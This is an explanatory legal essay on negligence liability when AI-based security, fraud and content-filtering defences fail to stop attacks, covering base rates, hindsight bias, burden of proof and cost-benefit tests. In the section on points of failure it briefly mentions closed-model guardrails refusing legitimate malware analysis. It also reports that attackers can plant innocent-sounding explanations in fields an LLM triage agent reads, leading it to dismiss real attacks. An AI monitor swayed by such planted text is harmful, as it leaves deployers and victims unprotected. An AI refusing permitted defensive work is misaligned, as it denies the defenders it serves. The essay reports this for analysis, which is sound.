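# Standards of care when defensive AI systems fail to stop attacks

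## What is a standard of care, and how can an AI defence fail?

A standard of care is the level of caution that the law expects of a person or an organisation. When someone sues for carelessness, the court measures the defendant's conduct against this standard. Courts have long applied such standards to drivers, doctors and alarm companies. Organisations now run defensive AI systems, which use machine learning or language models to detect, block or investigate attacks, fraud or harmful content. These systems sometimes miss what they are meant to catch. Few courts have ruled on such failures, so lawyers rely largely on general rules on carelessness and older cases about burglar and fire alarms.

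Defensive AI has three main uses. In security monitoring, software reads the records that computers and networks produce. If an employee's account logs in from an unfamiliar laptop at three in the morning and starts copying the customer database, the system alerts an analyst. In fraud detection, a bank's model scores each payment before the money leaves, and the bank may hold a transfer of someone's life savings to an account opened the day before. In content filtering, a platform runs a classifier over uploads so that it can remove material such as footage of a shooting before other users see it.

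The deployer is the organisation that runs the system to protect itself or others. It often buys the product or service from a vendor, which may build on a model trained by another company, the model developer. (Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a model as a mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs.) The attacker directly causes the harm. The victim may be the deployer itself or an outsider, such as a bank customer or a patient whose records leak.

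Deployers can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and run it on their own machines. They can use a closed model, such as Google's Gemini 4, only through its developer's service and under the developer's rules.

An AI system is never a defendant. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary of a July 2026 legal statement, says that English law does not treat AI as a legal person, so nobody is liable for its failures in the way that an employer is liable for an employee's. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted that statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that explains how English law applies to new technology. American lawsuits also depend on what people did. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, notes that claimants can sue developers, integrators,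 deployers and users together, then use the disclosure of documents to find out who controlled the risk.

### Negligence and the other kinds of liability

Negligence means breaching a duty to take reasonable care and thereby causing another person compensable harm. Its four elements are duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a clinic's monitoring system misses an intruder, who copies the patients' records and publishes them.

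The patients have to show that the clinic owed them a duty of care. US courts define this duty broadly, as Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), but in general it doesn't require anyone to stop a third party from doing harm. There are exceptions, for example where the defendant had custody of someone or made the danger worse, and a statute or a special relationship can also create a duty to act. Because the attacker is a third party, the patients would need to show that one of these exceptions applies.

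Breach means that the clinic's conduct fell below the standard of care. The usual standard is what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the same position. Some courts work this out by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. Choi applies this objective test to people who build AI and concludes that ignorance of a commonly used technique does not excuse them, but that they do not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few practitioners use.

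To prove causation, the patients must show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between the two was not too remote or unforeseeable. If the intruder copied everything within a minute, before any analyst could have read an alert, the clinic can argue that a better detector would not have prevented the harm. Och thinks causation may be the hardest element to prove in AI cases, because model behaviour can be opaque, updates alter it, and people often intervene between the output and the harm. Whittaker reports that English courts may ask whether the breach materially contributed to the damage, even where it was not a but-for cause.

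The last element is damage. Nobody has a claim over a near miss, however careless the clinic was. US courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss and leave the parties to rely on their contracts, which can make it harder for fraud victims to recover their money. Choi describes data-breach cases as a notable exception.

The wording of the negligence test varies from place to place. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a standard jury instruction, requires the claimant to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the negligence was "a substantial factor" in causing that harm. The instruction omits duty because in California the judge decides whether the defendant owed one.

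Such everyday lapses are ordinary negligence, and two New York alarm cases show how it differs from gross negligence. In the first, a fur dealer whose alarm stayed silent during a burglary complained that the alarm company had fitted one motion detector on each floor when it should have fitted two. New York's highest court treated that as ordinary negligence at most. The second case concerned a bank in Manhattan. Over a weekend in March 2004, burglars cut through the wall of its vault with gas torches and took nearly $590,000 in cash, plus the contents of more than 20 safe deposit boxes, and nobody called the police. The bank alleged that its two alarm companies had known for weeks, if not months, that the equipment was malfunctioning, and had neither investigated nor told anyone at the branch. In *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc*, Ciparick (2012) wrote for the court that those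 allegations, if true, amounted to gross negligence.

Gross negligence is a failure of care far worse than an ordinary lapse. In New York, when a claimant uses it to escape a contractual limit on liability, it means conduct that "smacks" of intentional wrongdoing or shows reckless indifference to the rights of others. The label mattered to the bank because both contracts capped the companies' liability at $250, and New York courts will not enforce such a cap against gross negligence. The ruling came before any trial, so it settled what the bank had to prove but not whether the companies had behaved that way.

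Sometimes a statute already sets the required precaution, and violating it can itself establish negligence, a rule American lawyers call negligence per se. LSU's *Negligence Per Se* gives the example of a driver without headlights who hits a child at night. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of US common law, the statute must aim to prevent the type of accident that occurred, and the victim must belong to the class of people it protects. A defendant who took reasonable care in trying to comply has an excuse. States differ on the effect of a violation. According to Justia's *Negligence Per Se*, some treat it only as creating a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut, and others treat it only as evidence of negligence. The Restatement volume concerns physical harm, so a claimant who has lost data or money can use it only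 by analogy.

Strict liability does not require carelessness. If a robot lawnmower has a defective vision system and injures a child, its producer can be liable under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 however careful its engineers were. The Act covers AI inside physical products. Whittaker reports that it probably does not cover software alone, though the Law Commission plans to review the point. Most defensive AI systems are software alone, so for now an English claimant will usually need a contract or proof of fault.

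Contractual duties are whatever the parties agreed. A vendor that promises to telephone within fifteen minutes of a serious alert, but takes an hour, is in breach even if nobody was at fault. Contract can also be the only basis for a claim. In the Manhattan case, the court let the bank sue one burglar-alarm company for breach of contract but dismissed its negligence claim, because the company owed the bank nothing beyond what it had agreed. The other company avoided liability entirely because of a clause under which the bank would seek recovery only from its own insurer. In *Sommer v Federal Signal Corp*, an earlier New York case, a fire-alarm company did owe a duty independent of its contract, because of the public interest in fire safety. It is unclear whether a court would treat a cyber-defence service more like a burglar alarm or a fire alarm.

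### Missed attacks and false alarms

A missed attack, or false negative, is an attack that the system failed to flag or stop. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless activity that the system flagged or blocked. Most detectors give each event a score and raise an alert or block the event if the score is above a threshold. The scores of attacks and harmless events overlap, since an intruder with a stolen password looks much like its owner. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events, and no setting removes both errors. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards institute NIST, reports that many organisations accept extra false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks.

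The trade-off in that choice depends on the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks. For example, a bank might handle a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. At one threshold, its model catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments, or about 10,000, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is a real fraud. At a lower threshold, the model catches 97 frauds and wrongly flags 3% of the honest payments. The bank stops seven more frauds but holds up about 20,000 more honest payments.

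*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports the same trade-off in a simulation of security monitoring at a large technology company. Simple rules for known attack patterns caught 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale counted only the highest-scoring alerts, up to a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the rules caught 1%. A catch rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting, a point NIST (2003) already made about testing such tools.

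Any one detector has this trade-off, but a better detector can catch more attacks for the same number of false alarms. In the same simulation, a design that combined weak signals about linked people, devices and programs caught 65% of the attacks with no more than one false alarm a day. Canale's simulated company recorded everything, which no real company does. On a real set of login records, his designs found the intruders' activity within that false-alarm limit only once.

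### Six points of failure

*Introducing the Funnel of Fidelity* (2019), a guide by the security firm SpecterOps, lists a chain of five steps that a defender must complete to deal with an attack: collection, detection, triage (sorting alerts to decide which need action and how soon), investigation and remediation. Dividing the ways a defence can fail into six helps to work out who was at fault, because different parties control them, and Och expects courts to consider the degree of control, among other things, when they decide who owed a duty.

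| Point of failure | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|
| 1. No sensor or log recorded the activity | Deployer |
| 2. The system recorded the activity but scored it low | Vendor or model developer for the scoring; deployer for the threshold |
| 3. A rule, a person or a model suppressed the alert | Whoever sets the exceptions and the triage policy, usually the deployer |
| 4. Nobody read the alert | Deployer, or a vendor that it pays to watch |
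| 5. The response came too late | Deployer |
| 6. The tool was unavailable, or refused the work | Vendor or model developer for a hosted service; deployer for a model on its own machines |

The first failure comes mostly from gaps in coverage. A deployer that keeps no database logs will not see anyone copying the database, whatever AI it has bought. Limited capacity can also cause this failure. NIST warned that most network sensors start to drop traffic as the volume rises, and so miss some attacks.

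Responsibility for low scores is harder to assign to one party. The vendor or model developer chooses the training data, while the deployer's administrators tune the system to local conditions. Accuracy also falls as attacks or normal behaviour change after training, which engineers call drift. Canale's complete system caught 61% of attacks in its main test, but only 17% when the attacks were of types left out of its tuning.

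Suppression has become more important since deployers began using language models for triage. In Canale's experiments, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it was given, along with 31–44% of the attacks. Attackers could make this worse by writing innocent-sounding explanations into fields that the model would read. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs of AI investigator on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario, 225 of them from real steps in the attack. Every design dismissed at least 40.4% of those 225, often because the model searched for related activity, found none, and took that as a reason to close the alert. A sixth design, in which one agent has to challenge another's conclusion and a third requires stronger evidence before closing anything, missed 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all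 alerts to human analysts, against 8.5–14.0% for the others, but since 18% of the alerts were real, most of the extra ones were worth investigating. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two rules about suspicious web requests, so the exact rates may not carry over to other attacks.

People also suppress alerts. In *Sommer*, a building's engineer phoned the monitoring company to have the fire alarm put back in service, but the dispatcher, apparently confused, took it out of service. A fire signal arrived about eight minutes later.

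Analysts still have to read the alerts that survive triage, and they can read only so many a day. When Canale simulated a company with ten times as many machines, the share of attacks caught within the same limit on false alarms halved. SpecterOps' *Detection Spectrum* (2020) points out that a broader detector makes the queue longer. A deployer that lowers its threshold without hiring more analysts may therefore only move its misses from the second point of failure to the fourth.

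Whether a response comes too late depends partly on how much the deployer lets the system do on its own. Many products can block an attack as well as report it. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007) describes how administrators usually choose whether to turn on blocking for each type of alert. Automatic blocking is fast, but a false alarm can then lock out a legitimate employee or stop a legitimate payment. If the deployer leaves blocking off, a person has to see the alert and respond in time.

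The sixth failure covers both outages and sabotage. Radack warned that attackers often target detection systems to keep them from detecting attacks, and advised deployers to harden every component and keep it up to date. With language models, the failure can also be a refusal. Developers fit closed models with guardrails, the refusals and filters that stop a model from answering requests flagged as dangerous, and a defender who pastes in a piece of malware and asks how it works can look much like someone who wants to write malware. The deployer cannot switch those guardrails off, but it chose the tool and could have kept a second one ready.

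## Does a missed attack show that the defence was inadequate?

One missed attack is usually weak evidence that a defence was inadequate, because even very accurate detectors miss some attacks when enough of them arrive. Suppose a company's computers produce 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events. On an average day it raises about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one alert in a hundred is real. It also misses about one attack every ten days, or 36 a year, even though only about one in ten million of the events it leaves unflagged is an attack.

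### The base-rate problem

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did a similar calculation for an office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers logged 1,000,000 records a day. Two intrusions a day each left traces in ten records, so 20 records in every million belonged to an attack. The share of alarms that are real then follows from Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

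share of alarms that are real = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + share of harmless events × false-alarm rate)

If the detector caught every intrusion but also flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 for about two-thirds of them to be real. The catch rate would matter much less. At that false-alarm rate, cutting the catch rate from 100% to 70% would only reduce the share of real alarms from about 66% to 58%.

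Axelsson thought that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon ignore all alarms. He mentioned old security lore that the time to get past a building's alarm is during the day, when the staff are used to it going off by mistake. His calculation used assumed inputs rather than measured ones, and newer designs can do better, as Canale's simulation suggests. But the arithmetic applies to any detector that looks for rare events.

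*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for a deployer, which is that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the system pointless. Catching more attacks also means more false alarms, so a deployer that wants alerts worth reading has to accept some misses. The 36 misses a year in the example could occur even with a good system run by careful people.

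### What one miss proves

Bayes' theorem also shows how strongly a miss suggests that a defender is careless. Suppose that 1,000 defenders each face one attack and 100 of them are careless. If careful defenders miss 1% of attacks and careless ones miss 20%, then 9 of the 900 careful defenders and 20 of the 100 careless ones miss their attack. Of these 29 defenders, 20 are careless, so a miss raises the probability of carelessness from 10% to about 69%.

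Now suppose the attack is much harder to spot, so that careful defenders miss it 20% of the time and careless ones 40%. Then 180 careful defenders and 40 careless ones miss it, and the chance that a defender who missed it is careless is only about 18%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the careless defenders' miss rate to the careful defenders', which is twenty to one for the easy attack and two to one for the hard one. Missing a well-known piece of malware is therefore much stronger evidence of carelessness than missing a new technique.

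The result also depends on the share of defenders who are careless, and the 10% used here is invented. If half of all defenders were careless, one who missed the hard attack would have a 67% chance of being careless, instead of 18%. Nobody has a reliable figure for this share, so the calculation is better for checking one's reasoning than for deciding a case.

Real defenders face many attacks, which makes a missed attack weaker evidence that the defence was inadequate. The table uses the same miss rates of 1% and 20%, with each attack treated as an independent test of the defence.

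| Attacks faced | Careful defenders with at least one miss | Careless defenders with at least one miss | Chance that a defender with at least one miss is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 69% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 51% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% | 15% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 10% |

After 1,000 attacks, practically every defender has missed at least one, so learning that a particular defender missed an attack leaves the chance that it was careless at the initial 10%. The company in the opening example would face that many attacks in little more than three months.

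The number of misses would be far more informative than a single miss. Over 1,000 attacks, a careful defender would miss about 10 and a careless one about 200. But the deployer rarely knows the number, because a missed attack stays hidden until some harm reveals it. Misses also tend to come in groups. An intruder who finds one blind spot can use it repeatedly, so fifty misses may result from a single fault.

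The outcome is still relevant. Wittlin (2016) argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision to the extent that bad decisions produce such outcomes more often than good ones do. In Wittlin's illustration, half of 200 decisions are bad. Three-quarters of the bad decisions turn out badly, and so do a quarter of the good ones. Someone who learns only that a decision turned out badly should raise their estimate of the chance that it was bad from 50% to 75%.

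Wittlin adds a condition for cases about how well someone judged a risk. The outcome has to suggest that the person's estimate was wrong, and the error has to suggest that the estimate was unreasonable. An estimate can be wrong but still reasonable. Suppose a hospital buys a detector after competent tests put its miss rate at 1%, and the true rate turns out to be 20%. A string of misses would be good evidence that the detector was poor, but weak evidence that the hospital was careless in choosing it.

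### Judging with hindsight

People who judge a missed attack already know how it ended, and this distorts their view of how likely it looked beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Fischhoff (1975) introduced the standard tasks for studying it, using short accounts of historical events. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), the bias arises because people do not realise how much their picture of the world changed when they learned of an event.

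Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects findings of negligence. They had 76 Stanford students listen to a half-hour recording, with slides, about whether the city of Duluth should pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter. One group heard a planning hearing held before any flood. Another heard a trial held after the city had decided not to hire the operator, a loose barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and the river had flooded a bakery. The testimony was practically identical. Both groups learned that the operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, and that the precaution was therefore worth taking if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

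Of the 25 students at the planning hearing, 6 (24%) wanted to hire the operator. Of the 26 at the trial, 15 (57.7%) held the city liable for not hiring the operator. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. Of those 25 students, 14 (56.0%) still held the city liable, almost the same share as in the second group.

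The experiment was small, and the students decided alone, without discussing the case as a real jury would. Nobody told the trial groups that the claimant had the burden of proof, and Kamin and Rachlinski accept that this may have exaggerated the gap. A trial may also make people more inclined to assign blame than a planning meeting does. If so, a deployer would still face that difference, because it chooses its threshold in a meeting and may have to defend it at a trial.

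Larger and more recent experiments found the same effect. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, based on two stories. In one, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier, decides that it won't flood this year, and spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens. Participants who read that a flood then killed three people thought a flood had been more likely, and the farmer more negligent, than participants who read that the river stayed low. When other participants saw both versions side by side, about 80% rated the farmer's negligence the same in each. So most people don't believe that luck should affect the answer, but it affects their judgement when they see only one case.

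Professional judges are also prone to hindsight bias. In an experiment summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, judges who knew the outcome of a criminal case thought the harm more foreseeable, and found negligence more often, than judges who did not.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025. The case for hindsight bias in liability judgments also rests on direct tests by Kamin and Rachlinski and by Kneer and Skoczeń, and on an analysis of 122 studies, cited by Wittlin, which concluded that the bias occurs under some conditions. The size of the effect in a real trial over a missed attack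 is unknown.

Several researchers have tried to reduce hindsight bias by warning people about it. In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) suspected that warnings in earlier studies failed because people received them after hearing the facts, and so gave the warning first. Among 132 online participants, the average estimate of how likely the defendant's behaviour was to cause injury was 56.0% without the warning and 41.9% with it. But the study had no group that judged the stories without knowing the outcome, so the warning may have removed the bias or may only have made people more cautious about giving high estimates.

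The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to tell people how likely the harm was before the event. When Kneer and Skoczeń added an expert witness who put the chance of a flood that year at 5%, participants who knew of the deaths no longer rated the farmer significantly more negligent than those who read the harmless ending. The same happened with their story about a speeding driver. However, over half of the participants in the flood experiment still put the chance above 5%, and people still wanted to punish the farmer more when workers had died. Showing participants both possible endings before saying which had occurred also removed the significant difference in negligence ratings for the flood. Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, report that one method brought judges' ratings of auditors back to about the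 level given by judges who did not know the outcome.

In a case about a missed attack, the equivalent of the 5% would be the detector's miss rate for that type of attack, measured in tests before the incident.

Courts could also keep the outcome from the jury, but this seldom works in a negligence case because the claimant has to prove damage. Conklin points out that even if a court splits the trial in two, jurors will guess that somebody was hurt. Hiding the outcome can also deprive the jury of useful evidence. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, which Wittlin discusses, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. A majority of the US appeals court held that the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because the officer hadn't known it. The dissenting judges thought the fact could help the jury decide what movement the officer had seen. Similarly, files recovered after a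 breach may help show what was on an analyst's screen at the time.

### Who has to prove what

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on whether a missed attack shows that the defence of personal data was inadequate. Its judgment in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, was its first to deal specifically with the security requirements of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to the case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024).

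In July 2019 the Bulgarian media revealed that someone had broken into the national tax agency's systems and that personal data from them had appeared online. The breach affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that criminals might misuse her data, blackmail her or even kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, reasoning that hackers had caused the breach and that she had not proved any failure in the agency's security. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU how to apply the GDPR.

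The CJEU held that a breach by outsiders does not by itself show that the safeguards were inappropriate. The GDPR requires a level of security appropriate to the risk, and the court read this as a duty to reduce the risk of breaches rather than eliminate it. The GDPR also requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, to be able to show that it complied. This requirement would be pointless if every breach automatically counted as a violation.

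But if someone sues for compensation, the controller must prove that its security was appropriate. The court thought that putting the burden of proof on victims would make their right to compensation much less effective. The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had recommended something similar, which SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023) described as liability for "presumed fault".

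National courts must examine the safeguards in two stages. They first identify the risks that the processing created, including how likely and serious they were, and then ask whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. The court must consider how the controller applied the measures and what effect they had in practice, not just what the controller intended, so a good security policy will not help an organisation that never followed it. An expert's report is not always necessary, for example where an independent authority has recently reviewed the security, and a judge must not treat a favourable report as conclusive.

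The tax agency had also argued that it could not be liable for a crime committed by strangers. The CJEU rejected this as a general defence. A controller whose own violation made the attack possible is responsible for it, but can escape liability by proving that the violation did not cause the claimant's damage. Claimants do not have to wait for a thief to use their data, because fear of misuse can itself count as damage (CJEU press release, *Cybercrime*, 2023).

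The judgment left it to the Bulgarian courts to decide whether the agency's safeguards had been good enough, and it concerned ordinary IT security rather than AI. But a detector that guards personal data is also a technical safeguard, so the same rules should apply when it misses an intruder. They would not help a company that loses money or trade secrets in an attack that involves no personal data.

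In an American negligence case, by contrast, the claimant has to prove all four elements of negligence, generally by showing that each is more likely than not. In the invented examples above, a 69% chance of carelessness would meet that standard and an 18% chance would not, but a court is unlikely to decide on such figures alone. Wittlin notes that courts have been reluctant to draw conclusions about one person's decision from statistics about many.

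Who bears the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If an intruder copies a clinic's patient records and the clinic no longer has any record of how its detector was set at the time, the clinic will struggle to prove under the GDPR that its security was appropriate. In the United States, the patients will struggle to prove that the clinic was careless, unless the court penalises it for destroying evidence. But other laws move the burden in particular situations. According to *Tort*, a Tampere University course page on cybersecurity law, an obvious harm or a departure from good practice can, in some legal systems, shift all or part of the burden to the party that caused the harm.

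American and English courts also sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the classic English case, *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upper window onto a man in the street. The man couldn't show what had gone wrong inside, but barrels don't normally fall out of windows without carelessness, so the dealer had to explain the accident. In the usual American version, the accident must be of a kind that seldom happens without negligence, and its cause must have been under the defendant's control. A jury may then infer negligence, although in most states it doesn't have to.

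A missed attack usually fits this doctrine badly. Careful defenders miss attacks too, the attacker is an independent cause, and the vendor may control how the system scores events. The argument is stronger when the facts are more specific, such as when a deployer switched its detector off for maintenance and forgot about it for two months, or when the detector let through a file that its vendor had told every customer to block. Few careful defenders would have these accidents, so in the earlier calculation, careless defenders would have them many times as often as careful ones.

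### How to assess a missed attack

Whoever has the burden of proof, the assessor needs to reconstruct the defence as it stood before the attack. The assessor should start by establishing which machines had sensors, which logs reached the model, and how soon they arrived. If any logs were missing, the assessor should ask why.

The assessor next needs to establish which version of the system was running, and with what threshold and exceptions. Vendors update their products often, and after a serious incident they may add detection for the attack that got through. If the current version raises an alert when run on the old data, that therefore proves nothing about the version that missed the attack. The assessor also needs to know who chose the threshold and what they knew about its miss rate at the time, which is only possible if the deployer kept records.

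Only then does it make sense to ask what a feasible alternative would have caught. The alternative should be something that a similar deployer could have bought or configured before the attack. It also has to be shown to work on more than that one attack, since an engineer can nearly always write a rule afterwards that would have caught it. Testing a detector on familiar material can overstate how well it works. Canale's system, for example, had a lower catch rate on unfamiliar types of attack. A fairer test would run the alternative on several weeks of the deployer's own traffic, mixed with other attacks of the same general kind.

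The same test also shows how many false alarms a change would have added. Suppose the company from the opening example could have lowered its threshold to catch 99.5% of attacks instead of 99%, while flagging 0.3% of harmless events instead of 0.1%. It would have missed about 18 attacks a year instead of 36, but its analysts would have had 2,000 more false alarms to read every day. At five minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work a day, or more than 20 extra analysts on eight-hour shifts. The company could reasonably say that it considered this change and decided against it. Suppose instead the assessor finds that someone had told the system to ignore a backup server, and that removing this exception would have exposed the intruder while adding only 20 false alarms a day. The company would find the exception much harder to explain, because reviewing those alarms would have taken less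 than two hours a day.

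## How do courts decide whether security was reasonable, and does that now require AI?

American courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit, as in the example of the threshold and the backup server. They also consider what similar organisations do, what published security frameworks recommend and what statutes require. Lawyers disagree about how far these factors oblige a defender to use AI.

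### Weighing cost against risk

Judge Learned Hand gave the comparison its best-known form in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings while the man in charge of it was away. Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for omitting adequate precautions if their burden (B) is less than the probability that the barge will break away (P) multiplied by the size of the loss if it does (L), or B < P × L.

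The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021) adapts this formula to the protection of personal information. The Sedona Conference is an American legal research institute, and its test is a proposal that no court has to follow. Under the test, omitting a safeguard is unreasonable if:

B2 − B1 < (P × H)1 − (P × H)2

B is again the burden, P is the probability of harm and H is the size of the harm. The number 1 marks the organisation's actual security, and 2 marks the security it would have had with the extra or different safeguard. So the left side is the burden the safeguard would have added, and the right side is the expected harm it would have removed.

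Suppose nobody at a company reviews security alerts overnight. A night shift would cost $400,000 a year, and a breach would do $20 million of harm. The chance of a breach is currently 5% a year, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. If the night shift would cut the chance to 2%, it would prevent $600,000 of expected harm for $400,000, so the company would be unreasonable to go without it. If it would cut the chance only to 4%, it would prevent $200,000 of expected harm, and the company could reasonably go without it.

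The company would be negligent either way under Hand's version, read literally, because $400,000 is less than the whole expected loss of $1 million. Sedona's version counts only the risk that a safeguard removes, which suits detectors because they always leave some risk.

Both sides of the formula include effects on other people. The $20 million has to cover the harm to customers whose data leaks. If the company counted only its own losses of, say, $5 million, even the more effective night shift would seem to prevent just $150,000 of harm a year. The burden also includes the trouble a safeguard causes outsiders, such as when a stricter fraud filter blocks honest customers' payments, and any new risks the safeguard creates. For example, the Sedona Conference mentions that encrypting the traffic between two computers protects the data but can also hide an attack.

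Courts apply the test as of the time of the breach and consider only risks that the organisation knew or could reasonably have known about. They also examine what the organisation actually did. A company that buys an excellent detector but installs it on only half its servers gets no credit for the other half if covering them would have been worth the cost.

The obvious weakness is P, because no company can be sure that its yearly risk is 5% rather than 3%, and a difference of that size can change the result in the example. The Sedona Conference admits that a cynic would expect judges to choose whatever probability produces the result they want. It answers that security specialists have established methods for estimating likelihood, including one from NIST. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), Hand himself acknowledged the "inherent uncertainties" of applying the formula, though he still thought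 it could help identify which factor would decide a case.

That more modest use doesn't need an exact P. The night shift pays for itself if it cuts the yearly risk by more than two percentage points, and experts can debate whether that is plausible without agreeing on the risk itself. If a breach would do $50 million of harm, the cut only has to exceed 0.8 points. If it would do $5 million, the cut has to exceed 8 points, which is impossible when the whole risk is 5%. The formula therefore works best when the safeguard is very cheap or the possible harm is very large.

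Federal appeals court rulings on the approach have been mixed. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), one court interpreted the federal ban on unfair business practices to require a cost-benefit analysis of a hotel group's security. In *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), another court threw out an order requiring a company to have "reasonable" security because it did not specify what that meant.

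### Custom, frameworks and statutes

Because probabilities are hard to prove, claimants often compare the defendant's security with that of its peers, and sometimes they have to. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), a customer sued its service provider after a breach and lost before trial because it had offered no evidence of the security ordinarily used in the provider's industry.

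A practice counts as an industry custom only if most of the industry follows it and the defendant should have known about it. In a 2008 case about the Staten Island Ferry, a federal appeals court held that the precautions of one other ferry operator did not amount to a custom. Publications such as the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), which advises security chiefs on preparing for AI-driven attacks, may shape a future custom, but their recommendations don't qualify as one until firms act on them.

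Industry custom is only evidence of what is reasonable, and it helps claimants more than defendants. Under Sedona's approach, an organisation that departs from custom in a way that increases risk must justify doing so. It can argue that the custom is unwise, its own risks are different, its alternative works at least as well, or the customary safeguard would have cost more than it was worth. An organisation that followed custom has some evidence of care, but a court can still decide that the whole industry was too slow to adopt better safeguards.

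Published frameworks are more specific than industry custom. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework sorts security work into groups such as detection and response without requiring any particular technology. In 2016, California's attorney general described the 20 controls then on the Center for Internet Security's list as the minimum for reasonable security. Such guidance does not bind courts, so following it doesn't guarantee a finding of reasonable security.

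The Ohio Data Protection Act goes further and gives an organisation that "reasonably conformed" to a recognised framework a safe harbour, or legal defence, against tort claims, including negligence. The organisation's security programme must suit its size and activities, the sensitivity of its data, the cost of security tools and its resources. The Act does not rank these factors, so a small clinic with very sensitive records and little money can't be certain that adopting part of a framework will protect it.

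Statutes mostly use general words as well. Article 32 of the GDPR, which the CJEU interpreted in the Bulgarian case, requires appropriate security. According to *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean for European and US Cybersecurity* (2026) by Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, NIS2, an EU directive on critical services, requires organisations to have security policies and makes their boards personally liable for failures in managing cyber risk. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule covers customer information at certain financial companies. Part 500, the cybersecurity regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), covers the banks, insurers and other firms the department supervises.

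These yardsticks have different effects when a defender complied and an attacker got in anyway:

| Yardstick | Effect of compliance after a breach |
|---|---|
| Sedona's test | Security was reasonable if every further safeguard would have cost at least as much as it was worth |
| Industry custom | Evidence of reasonable care, which a court can reject |
| NIST or CIS framework | Evidence of reasonable care, which a court can reject |
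| Ohio's safe harbour | Defence to tort claims, if the programme suited the organisation |
| GDPR Article 32 | No violation of the article, if the organisation can prove that its security was appropriate |
| NIS2 | Helps to answer the regulator, but the organisation must still report a significant incident within 24 hours |
| Safeguards Rule, Part 500 | Evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case, but usually not conclusive |

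Non-compliance tends to count for more than compliance. The Sedona Conference would presume that security was unreasonable if an organisation broke a rule requiring a specific safeguard, but the organisation could rebut this by showing that the safeguard wasn't worth its cost. Courts disagree about which rules have this effect. Federal judges in Georgia have let claimants use the FTC Act to establish negligence per se, and in one case the Safeguards Rule too. A federal appeals court in another region refused to allow this for the FTC Act because Congress gave only the FTC the power to enforce it.

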